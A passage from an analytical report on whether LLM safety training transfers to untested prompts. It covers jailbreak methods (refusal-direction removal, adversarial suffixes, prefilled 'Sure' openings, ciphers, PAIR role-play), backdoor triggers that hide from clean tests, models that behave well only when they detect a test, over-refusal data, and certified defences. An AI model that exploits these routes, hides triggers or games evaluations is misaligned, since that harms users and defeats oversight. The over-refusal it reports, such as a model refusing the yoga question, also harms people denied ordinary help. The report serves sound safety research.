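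*HealMed* (2026) reports refusal rates by language for four commercial models on ordinary medical questions. GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 questions in nine languages, and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. Of the newer models, GPT-5.4 refused two questions and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. These results measure over-refusal, so they don't show whether the models refuse harmful requests in those languages.

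Governments have begun to test this together. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with partners including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and covered five categories of harm. They mainly aimed to develop a common method and to compare automatic graders with human graders, so the exercise was not designed to certify any model.

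Certifying each language separately would take far more data. By the same calculation as for separate topics, a developer would need about 425,000 answers with no failures to promise a failure rate of at most 0.1% in each of 60 languages. The developer would also need graders who can recognise harmful answers in each language.

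## Why does trained behaviour reach some new prompts and not others?

The same safety tuning made Qwen-3-8B safer in Thai and less safe in Javanese, although the training data contained neither language. Researchers have offered several explanations for such differences, and the experiments support some much better than others. A developer would most like an explanation that could be used to predict which untested prompts will fail.

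### A direction that controls refusal

For each token in a prompt, a model keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer adds to. An activation is a vector, so it can point more or less strongly in any given direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

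They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each group. The difference between the two averages is a vector r. Every layer and every token position after the instruction gives a different r, so they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. Then they changed the activations x while the model was running, in one of two ways:

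- Removal: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂
- Addition: x′ = x + r

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x is the strength of the refusal signal in x. If r̂ is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), the strength is 3, and removing the signal leaves (0, 4).

Removing the signal tests whether the models need it to refuse. They had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing once the signal was removed. Adding the signal was enough to make them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

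On this account, a model refuses a new prompt only if the prompt raises the signal. This seems to fit how attacks work. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings of text an attacker appends to a request, work partly by suppressing the signal.

In some models, though, refusal depends on more than this signal. When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction from the weights of Llama-2 70B, the model complied with 62.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 4.4% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. After the same edit, Qwen 14B complied with at least 74% either way. Llama evidently had another mechanism for refusal that the system prompt could activate.

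### The same signal in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, repeated the experiment in 14 languages. Removing a direction computed only from English prompts made models comply far more often in the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. This is strong evidence that one mechanism drives refusal in many languages, and it helps explain how English safety data can improve refusals in other languages.

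One proposed explanation for why refusal fails in some languages is that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English, so a harmful prompt may not raise the refusal signal enough. The study measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the four other languages reported. But the score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), even though the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. A developer who relied on the score to choose between the two would have given more safety training to German, although Yoruba needed it more.

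Adding the refusal direction is a more direct test, because it should bring refusal back if a missing signal were the only problem. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* tried this on Qwen2.5-14B, using the English direction.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
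| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The direction restored refusal almost completely in Belarusian but only about halfway in the other two. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language tested, including their own. Adding such a direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so the Belarusian result shows that the model can refuse in Belarusian, but not that it can tell which Belarusian requests to refuse.

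Later work has also questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that the directions differed. Adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, but removing one left other components of refusal in place. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the number of directions as an open question.

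As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal intact. Refusal can therefore fail to transfer in the same two ways as with translated requests. The model may not detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and help anyway.

### Does refusal training teach shortcuts?

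Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that the second kind of failure is common because refusal training teaches models to react to surface cues instead of using what they know. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on 5,000 illegal instructions paired with short refusals and 30,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Then they tested the models on plain illegal requests and four kinds of disguised request.

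They sampled many answers to each request and counted an attack as successful only if every answer was unsafe. The table gives the success rates against the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the rates with their remedy, which trains the model to reason before it answers.

| Request | Refusal training, one greedy answer | Refusal training, 8 answers | Refusal training, 64 answers | Reasoning training, one greedy answer |
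|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal request | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak template | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher-style prompt | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

The fall from left to right does not prove their conclusion that the model has enough safety knowledge and that refusal training fails to bring it out consistently. The measure is too generous, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer 95% of the time still has a 96% chance of at least one safe answer in 64. A model that refused 5% of all prompts at random, with no knowledge of harm, would look almost perfectly safe. For the 32% of persuasive requests where all 64 answers were unsafe, the model's chance of giving a safe answer was probably below 5%, which is little evidence of hidden knowledge.

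Comparing two training set sizes gives better evidence for shortcuts. The 8-billion-parameter model failed on 7.5% of plain illegal requests when trained on only 800 illegal and 2,500 ordinary instructions, and on 3.5% when trained on the larger set. But the larger set raised failures on three of the four unfamiliar kinds of prompt, from 31.5% to 45.5% on jailbreak templates, from 50% to 58% on cipher-style prompts and from 84% to 92% on persuasion. Failures on the fourth kind, past-tense requests, fell from 66% to 50%. One would expect this overall pattern if the model was learning a narrow cue. However, the extra ordinary instructions could also have made the model more likely to comply, and the 70-billion-parameter model got worse on only one of the four unfamiliar kinds.

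### Stock refusals and reasons

Varying the training answers while keeping the prompts the same gives a cleaner test. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason. They fine-tuned base models on 256 harmful prompts with different versions of the answers, plus 1,024 general instructions. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered harmless prompts that sound harmful (XSTest and OKTest) and harmful prompts (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

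| Training answers to harmful prompts | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the stock refusal statement nearly doubled the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered, with only a small increase in harmful answers. This is probably because the same "Sorry" follows every harmful training prompt, so the model easily learns to associate it with refusal triggers of the kind that Xue and colleagues studied. To predict a sentence about the penalties for counterfeiting money, however, the model has to use what the prompt asks for.

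Training on reasons also improved transfer to new harmful prompts. Across four harder test sets, Mistral-7B complied 27% of the time after training on stock statements alone, 16% after training on statements with reasons, and 15% after training on reasons alone. The differences were smaller for Llama (25%, 21% and 20%). So the reasons account for most of the gain on harmful prompts, and the stock statements are the main cause of the needless refusals.

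The position of the stock statement also mattered, which fits an argument by Qi and colleagues (2025) that safety training mainly alters the first few words of an answer. Training can make harmful answers rare by changing only the probability of the first token. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 20% of the time and gives real help in 90% of those replies, for a failure rate of 18%. If training cuts the chance of "Sure" to 2% and changes nothing else, the failure rate drops to 1.8%. But some services let the user write the start of the model's answer, and anyone who starts it with "Sure" will still get real help 90% of the time.

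On this view, a refusal rate measured in the ordinary way is weak evidence of how the model will continue an answer that has already started badly. Kim and Kim's results don't test this directly, since they never made the model continue from an opening they had chosen.

### Reasoning about the request

The remedy in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* also changes the training answers. A stronger model receives each illegal instruction with written guidelines, such as to consider the user's intent, and writes its reasoning followed by a refusal. A filter keeps only the examples whose reasoning follows the guidelines. The researchers then delete the guidelines from the prompts and fine-tune on the filtered examples, so that the fine-tuned model learns to reason this way without being told.

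The gains on disguised requests were large, but they depended on the quality of the reasoning in the training examples. When an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, wrote the examples instead of GPT-4o, persuasion succeeded 80% of the time and even plain illegal requests succeeded 18% of the time. An automated attack called PAIR, which often invents roles and scenarios, still succeeded on 68% of requests against the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding a guideline about such roles to the prompt cut this to 14%. The same guideline didn't help the model with ordinary refusal training, where PAIR's success rate stayed at 96%. The training had taught the model to use guidelines, including one it hadn't seen, but someone had to know about the attack to write that guideline.

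Two older methods, which train the model's activations directly, worked better against persuasion than learning to give reasons. On a different Llama model, they cut the success rate of persuasion from 32% to 2% and 4%, while learning to give reasons cut it to 26%. Learning to give reasons can therefore improve transfer, but other methods sometimes work better.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar method used for the company's o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt, had the model reason about the policy and answer, and removed the policy from the prompt before fine-tuning on the reasoning and answers. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that was given the policy. The finished model recalls the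 policy from its weights and reasons about it before answering.

An example from the announcement shows why this might help with ciphers. A user asked how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website, writing the request in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. In its reasoning, the model o1 decoded the text, identified that the user wanted to avoid the police, compared this with the policy and refused.

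Once the model has decoded the request, the plain-English version is part of the text it uses to choose its answer. Refusal can then carry over even if the cipher text and the plain text don't have similar features, as long as the model can decode the prompt and applies the policy to the decoded request.

OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike those in training, but one worked example doesn't show how far that generalization extends. A fair test would use encodings and languages absent from the safety training. In Neuwinger and colleagues' study, OpenAI's later open reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, rarely gave harmful answers to translated requests. This counts as transfer only for languages missing from its safety training, and the model also often refused harmless prompts.

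Written rules can become a shortcut. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that giving a model an explicit list of rules encouraged it to match requests against the list. It then refused more harmless prompts and remained vulnerable to hazards the list didn't mention. Training on varied cases generalized better than training on a fixed list. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, found that translating the reasoning as well as the prompts improved safety in other languages. This suggests that reasoning learned in one language doesn't automatically work in another.

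### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Sometimes a developer wants a behaviour not to transfer to new prompts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) mentions *inoculation prompting* as one way to put undesirable training data into context. If some training examples show a model cheating on tests, the developer edits the prompts in those examples to include an instruction to cheat. The model can then link the cheating to that instruction, which the developer leaves out when people use the model.

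The cue appears in every training prompt with cheating but in no prompt in use, so the prompt distributions for training and use have different supports. The method works only if the cheating does not carry over to prompts without the cue. Developers fear this same failure to transfer when the trained behaviour is refusal.

A model can also learn a cue that nobody intended, such as signs that a prompt is a test. OpenAI warns that training meant to make a model better behaved might instead make it better at detecting tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test and otherwise fails 5% of the time. If it detects 99% of test prompts, its failure rate in the test is 0.05%, and there is a 22% chance that 3,000 answers will contain no failures. If it wrongly detects a test in 1% of real prompts, its failure rate in use is 4.95%, which is 99 times the rate in the test.

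This is an ordinary prompt shift, in which unrecognised prompts are 99 times as common in use as in the test. But the developer can't see which prompts the model recognised, so they can't calculate the density ratio and correct for the shift. Using real conversations as test prompts, as OpenAI does for some of its evaluations, makes it harder for the model to tell test prompts from those in use.

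A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a cue that someone planted on purpose, usually by adding examples to the training data. It might be an odd phrase that never appears in ordinary prompts. Adding clean data doesn't necessarily weaken the trigger's effect. In the linear example of fine-tuning, let the first feature mark a harmful request and the second mark the trigger. Suppose the model complies with 20% of harmful requests before training, and the planted examples teach it to comply when both features are present.

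With the planted examples alone, training splits the change equally between the two weights. The model then complies with 93% of requests that contain the trigger and 65% of those that don't, so an ordinary test would quickly reveal the problem. If the training data also includes clean examples that hold the model to its original behaviour when the trigger is absent, the first weight returns to zero and the entire change is in the second. The model still complies with 93% of requests that contain the trigger, but its compliance with all other requests returns to 20%, so a held-out test without the trigger gives the same results as before the attack.

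### When narrow tuning spreads

Training can affect too many prompts as well as too few. For example, models tuned to write insecure code can start to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and OpenAI's midtraining study tests for it with prompts from Betley and colleagues (2025).

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model did better than a baseline, trained with the same computing power but without this data, on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, cheating and harmful advice. The model still improved on tests unrelated to health when the trait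 data came only from health conversations, and on health tests when the data excluded health and science.

OpenAI's midtraining study, published three months earlier, found that trained behaviour spread much less. One copy of a model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, about AI systems that choose to behave well. A second copy trained on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third trained on neither set. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but had no safety training.

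On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the three models ranked as expected. The gap between them narrowed on textbook questions, mostly disappeared in conversations, and was not significant when the models acted as agents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about bad behaviour did better than the model that had read about good behaviour.

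The two studies are compatible because they trained models differently, one on stories about other AI systems and the other with rewards for the model's own answers. The midtraining result fits the view that training has less effect on prompts that are less like the training data. The trait result is harder to reconcile with that view, unless the model represents honesty about medicine and honesty about code in similar ways.

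Either kind of spread is a problem for a guarantee made before further tuning. The guarantee applies only to the weights that were tested, and later tuning on an unrelated task can change the failure rate on any prompt, including those in the original test. Even tuning a model to copy refusals can make it comply with more harmful requests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tuned three small models on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. On a different multilingual test, their rates of harmful compliance rose by up to 16.6 percentage points.

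A developer could try to carry the old limit over by measuring how much the output distributions have changed. Let D be the average KL divergence between the old and new distributions on prompts from the tested source. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + √(D/2)

The added term stays below 0.1 percentage points only if D is below 0.000002. At D = 2 the limit rules nothing out, and Rafailov and colleagues used KL targets higher than 2 in training. Running the test again is far more practical. The developer can reuse the same 3,000 prompts, as long as nobody used them or their earlier results to decide how to do the new tuning.

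Earlier training may limit the harm from later fine-tuning on bad advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one of which had already gone through their trait training. Both models got worse on health, but the trait-trained model declined somewhat less and kept far more of its good behaviour on unrelated tests. However, the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits.

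### Which explanations predict transfer?

A developer with the model's weights can try to predict transfer before the model answers the new prompts, by computing either the refusal signal r̂ · x for each prompt or the similarity between the activations or gradients for old and new prompts. But these measurements have been unreliable so far. The silhouette score ranked languages almost correctly in Qwen2.5-14B but put German and Yoruba in the wrong order in Llama-3.1-8B. In the retokenization study, bringing the activations much closer together did not fix most of the failures. These methods also require the new prompts, so developers can't use them to test for a disguise that nobody has thought of.

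At least one prediction based on the idea of shortcuts has been confirmed. If stock refusals teach a model to rely on surface cues, then removing those refusals should make it refuse fewer harmless prompts that contain the cues, and in Kim and Kim's experiments it did. But the theory still mostly describes jailbreaks after they happen, and it doesn't predict which cue a model will learn. Wang, Qin and colleagues showed that disguised requests produce activations that overlap with those of harmless ones, but they had to choose the disguises first.

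When trained behaviour carries over because the model reasons about rules, a developer can check a condition for it in advance. For example, before testing harmful requests in a new cipher, the developer can check whether the model decodes harmless text in it. If it does, refusal should carry over to the extent that the model applies its policy to the decoded text, and tests on plain-English requests provide some evidence about that. The effects of cues such as inoculation prompts are even easier to predict if the developer added the cues, but nearly impossible to predict if someone else did.

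Nobody can yet predict how far the effects of narrow tuning will spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the transfer from health to other subjects "was initially surprising to us". OpenAI's midtraining researchers had no good explanation for why training on stories about badly behaved AI systems sometimes led to better behaviour than training on stories about well-behaved ones.

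## Can anything be guaranteed for every possible prompt?

A guarantee that held for every prompt would cover even harmful requests disguised in ways nobody has thought of, so a developer would no longer need to predict which new prompts the model will refuse. Some theorems suggest that training alone can't give a language model such a guarantee. Certain systems have one anyway, because they control which answers can reach the user, whatever the prompt. But their guarantees are usually much narrower than "the model refuses harmful requests".

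### A bad component and a long enough prompt

Suppose part of a language model produces bad behaviour, and safety training has made that behaviour rare but hasn't eliminated it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, some prompt will elicit that behaviour. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds (first published in 2023), scores every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and measures a model's behaviour by the average score of its answers to a prompt.

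They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a whole text, including the prompt. P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of the bad component to

(α / (1 − α)) · (P₋(s) / P₊(s))

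A prompt that the bad component would be much more likely to write therefore makes the model continue like the bad component.

The theorem needs two conditions. The bad component must stay bad after every prompt, with an average score of at most some negative number γ. It must also be *distinguishable* from the good one. This means that when sentences come from P₋, the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence averages more than some positive number β, however long the text already is. Each further sentence then typically multiplies the odds by at least e^β. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any small ε there is a prompt with a length of

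(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β sentences

that brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

For example, let α be one in a million and let each sentence of the prompt multiply the odds of the bad component by e⁵, or about 148. Its weight is then 0.015% after one sentence, 2.2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. If safety training made α a thousand times smaller, an attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences. Sampling 100 answers and returning the best-scoring one would add only 0.9 sentences to the prompt length in the theorem.

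Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract the model's real components, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as P₋. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences written by the copy, close to the number predicted from the fitted values of α and β. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the same method would extract dangerous instructions.

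They also found that β was about five times smaller in the version of the model without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### How much depends on the assumption

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If one part of the model behaves badly after every prompt, and a prompt can always supply more evidence for that part, then enough evidence will make the model as a whole behave badly. The important question is whether real models have such a part.

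The theorem doesn't apply to every model. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and writes each sentence independently, with a 1% chance that it is bad. Bad behaviour is always possible, and the bad sentences are easy to tell from the good ones, yet no prompt can raise the rate above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply because the model can't be split in the required way. A component with a fixed weight α that wrote only bad sentences would make the probability of n bad sentences in a row at least α for every n. For this model, that probability is 0.01ⁿ, which falls below any fixed α as n grows.

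A more realistic exception is a model that can recover. If it still sometimes goes back to answering politely after three paragraphs of abuse, those paragraphs haven't locked it into a bad component. Training a model to refuse partway through a harmful conversation aims to give it this ability to recover.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that every safety-trained model has a prompt that breaks it, but it does show that a model can behave well on average and still behave badly after particular prompts. For example, a model could have a bad component with a weight of one in a million, pass a test of 3,000 prompts without a failure, and still behave badly almost every time after a particular four-sentence prompt. The Llama experiment and the success of role-play jailbreaks are some evidence that real models behave partly like such mixtures.

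The result also concerns a model with fixed weights whose answers go straight to the user. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, and they recommend methods that control the model while it runs.

### Can failures be calculated in advance?

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that calculating a model's failure rate without running it on every prompt can be intractable. They treat writing a safe answer as a prediction game. At each step the model predicts whether a token belongs in the safest answer it could give, and each wrong prediction counts as a mistake.

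The *Littlestone dimension* of a set of possible safe answers is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible player of this game. Earlier work showed that no algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor in polynomial time, assuming a standard conjecture about hard problems. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict in a practical amount of time how many mistakes a model will make.

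This result is about running time, so the number can still be computed in principle. A crude upper limit is also easy to find, because a player who always goes with the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. With a million possible safe answers, that player makes at most 19 mistakes. The game also doesn't measure harm, since a good refusal in unexpected words would count as several mistakes.

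Spelda and Stritecky add that the difficulty of calculating how many mistakes are possible may help safety, because attackers can't calculate the number either. This is only partly reassuring, since an attacker can try prompts until one works without knowing the number.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a question closer to a guarantee for every prompt. A transformer encoder is a network that reads a text and can return a verdict on it, as a safety filter does. They asked whether an algorithm can determine if any input makes a given encoder accept. No algorithm can do this in every case for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. An algorithm does exist for encoders that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but in some settings its worst-case running time must grow faster than any polynomial.

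These obstacles apply to a procedure that must work for every model, but a developer needs a proof about only one system and can design that system to make the proof easy.

### Answers from an approved list

The simplest such design is a system that can only return answers from an approved list. A language model reads the prompt and picks one of, say, 500 answers that people have checked. If none of the 500 is forbidden, the failure rate f(x) is zero for every prompt x, including prompts in cipher or Swahili. The proof does not depend on the model, so it would hold even if an attacker had trained the model.

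Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this, because the system gives forbidden answers no probability for a prompt to increase.

The system can't give any answer that isn't on its list. The list can also guarantee harmless answers only if each one is harmless after every prompt. The answer "Yes, that is safe", for example, may be fine for one question and deadly for another.

### A guide that never sees the prompt

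*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that replaces the list with a second language model. VALID is meant for products with a narrow purpose, such as a medical chatbot that shouldn't help with tax fraud. The main model, L, can be any capable language model. The second model, the guide G, is much smaller, is trained only on text about the permitted subject, and never receives the user's prompt.

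The system answers a prompt x as follows:

1. The main model samples an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The software calculates L(y|x), the main model's probability for that answer, and G(y), the guide's.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), the user receives the answer. The developer chooses the number k in advance.
4. Otherwise the software discards the answer and tries again. After T failed tries, it abstains.

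Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system returns y. On any one try, the main model proposes y with probability L(y|x). If y fails the check, the system can't return it on that prompt. If y passes, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the chance of returning it on that try is no higher than this. Adding up the T tries gives

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every prompt x

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no wording, encoding or attack can raise the limit.

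For example, suppose k is 3 and one try is allowed. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer an average probability of 0.01, the limit is (8 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²². If the average is 0.1, as it might be for an answer on the permitted subject, the limit is (8 × 0.1)²⁰, or about 1%. If the average is 0.2, the limit is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer, which does no harm if the developer wants that answer.

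A jailbreak is meant to make the forbidden answer very likely under the main model, but this check rejects such an answer unless it is also likely under the guide. The answer in the first case can pass only if its probability under the main model, given the prompt, is below 10⁻²².

### How well VALID worked

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computing news, and medical questions. The medical system used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. The off-topic answers came from existing collections, such as film reviews for Shakespeare and general-knowledge answers for medicine.

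With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic samples had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three tests. For the median off-topic medical answer, the limit was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability Llama gave that answer after an ordinary prompt.

A developer would more likely start by choosing a limit and then ask how it affects the product. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, Llama alone scored 73.4%. For the certified system, a question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the check also accepted the correct answer written out in full. The score fell to 66.7% when every sampled off-topic answer had to have a limit of at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% with the stricter maximum of 10⁻¹⁰.

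### From unseen prompts to unseen answers

The main weakness of the limit is that it applies to one exact answer at a time, while the failure rate f(x) includes every way of explaining tax fraud. An explanation with 34 places where either of two words would do has about 17 billion versions. If each version had a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits would add up to 1.7, which doesn't constrain f(x) because a failure rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

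Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ on the probability of giving a particular forbidden answer to a request. This is low enough for a single forbidden answer, which would appear at most about 0.3 times a year. But a thousand different forbidden answers, each with that limit, could together appear about 315 times a year.

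For forbidden answers of one length N, adding up the limits gives

f(x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(F)

where G(F) is the probability that the guide, running on its own, would write any forbidden answer of that length. This does limit the whole failure rate for every prompt, and a developer could in principle estimate G(F) by sampling from the guide. But with k = 3, N = 20 and one try, the factor in front is about 10¹⁸. To prove a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the guide would have to write a forbidden answer less than once in 10²¹ tries, which no test could confirm.

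Nobody can list all the forbidden answers either, so Emde and colleagues use a sample of them. Their certificate for a whole subject is the highest limit for any answer in that sample. A new forbidden answer could have a higher limit, especially if it resembles permitted text more closely than the samples do. For example, the guide might assign a much higher probability to an answer about tax written in the style of a medical leaflet than to an answer about geography.

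The developer therefore no longer has to worry about how an attacker might phrase a request, which is progress. But the certificate may not extend to forbidden answers outside the sample, so it depends on how well the sample represents them, much as a held-out test depends on its source of prompts.

The guide also evaluates an answer without the prompt, so its result is the same whatever the question was. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer from a tax chatbot to a question about filing returns but terrible advice about how often to shower.

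A small guide also can't reliably distinguish texts by their meaning. "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Never take these tablets with alcohol" contain nearly the same words, and a guide trained on medical text may assign both a high probability. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot on topic, but it can't guarantee that the advice is safe. A general-purpose assistant would benefit even less, since its guide would have to assign high probability to ordinary chemistry, programming and fiction, which many harmful answers resemble.

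### Sampling what several models agree on

A different method avoids the need to list forbidden answers. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which the developer believes that at least s are safe without knowing which. (Here k is a number of models, not VALID's threshold.) In each round, the software picks a model at random and samples an answer from it. It then asks every model for its probability of giving that answer, and accepts the answer with probability

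(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

In any one round, the chance of returning a particular answer works out to the average of the s lowest probabilities. That is no higher than the average over any s models, including the s safest. Adding up all the forbidden answers and all R rounds gives

failure rate of the system ≤ R · (average failure rate of the s safest models)

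This holds for every prompt and every set of forbidden answers, so the developer doesn't need to define the set. For example, if two of three models fail on a prompt 0.01% of the time and the third always fails, then with ten rounds the system fails at most 0.1% of the time.

However, the guarantee is relative to the models' own behavior, so if a cipher makes all three comply, the limit is useless for that prompt. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to help more with hidden triggers, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than with jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once.

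The system also abstains often unless the safe models give similar probabilities to the same answers. In one example from the paper, with three models and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This bound is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty, but using fifty rounds also multiplies the limit on the failure rate by fifty. For long answers from separately trained language models, the overlap may be close to zero.

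Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts, using three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. The system never returned such an image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify unsafe models and exclude them from the decision. It proves that this version keeps risk below a threshold the developer can control.

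### Certificates for limited changes to a prompt

Some certificates cover only prompts that differ from a known one in a limited way. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defends against adversarial suffixes with a method called erase-and-check. A filter checks the full prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to d tokens, and checks each shortened version. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful.

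If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must flag the altered prompt too. For d = 20, this guarantee covers about 10¹⁰⁰ different endings to each request, and the developer needs to test the filter only on the original.

With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, it was 100% on 120 held-out prompts. The theorem guarantees that the filter's average accuracy on a set or distribution of harmful prompts carries over when any short ending is added to those prompts, but not that the filter will catch every harmful request. Even if the 120 held-out prompts were independent draws from one source, the filter could still miss up to 2.5% of prompts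 from that source, at 95% confidence.

The filter must also avoid flagging harmless prompts, and each extra version it checks is another chance for a false alarm. For example, deleting the last word of "how to build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that any good filter should flag. Erase-and-check still classified 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

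The computing time rises steeply if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For one unbroken block of up to 30 inserted tokens, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt. For scattered tokens, the software has to try every combination, so the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six.

Erase-and-check can't undo a substitution, because deleting a replacement token doesn't restore the original one. *Randomized smoothing* can cover substitutions. The software makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs a detector on each and uses the share that the detector flags. Suppose each copy hides every token independently with probability 0.9. If an attacker changes d tokens, a copy can reveal the change only if at least one of those tokens is visible, so

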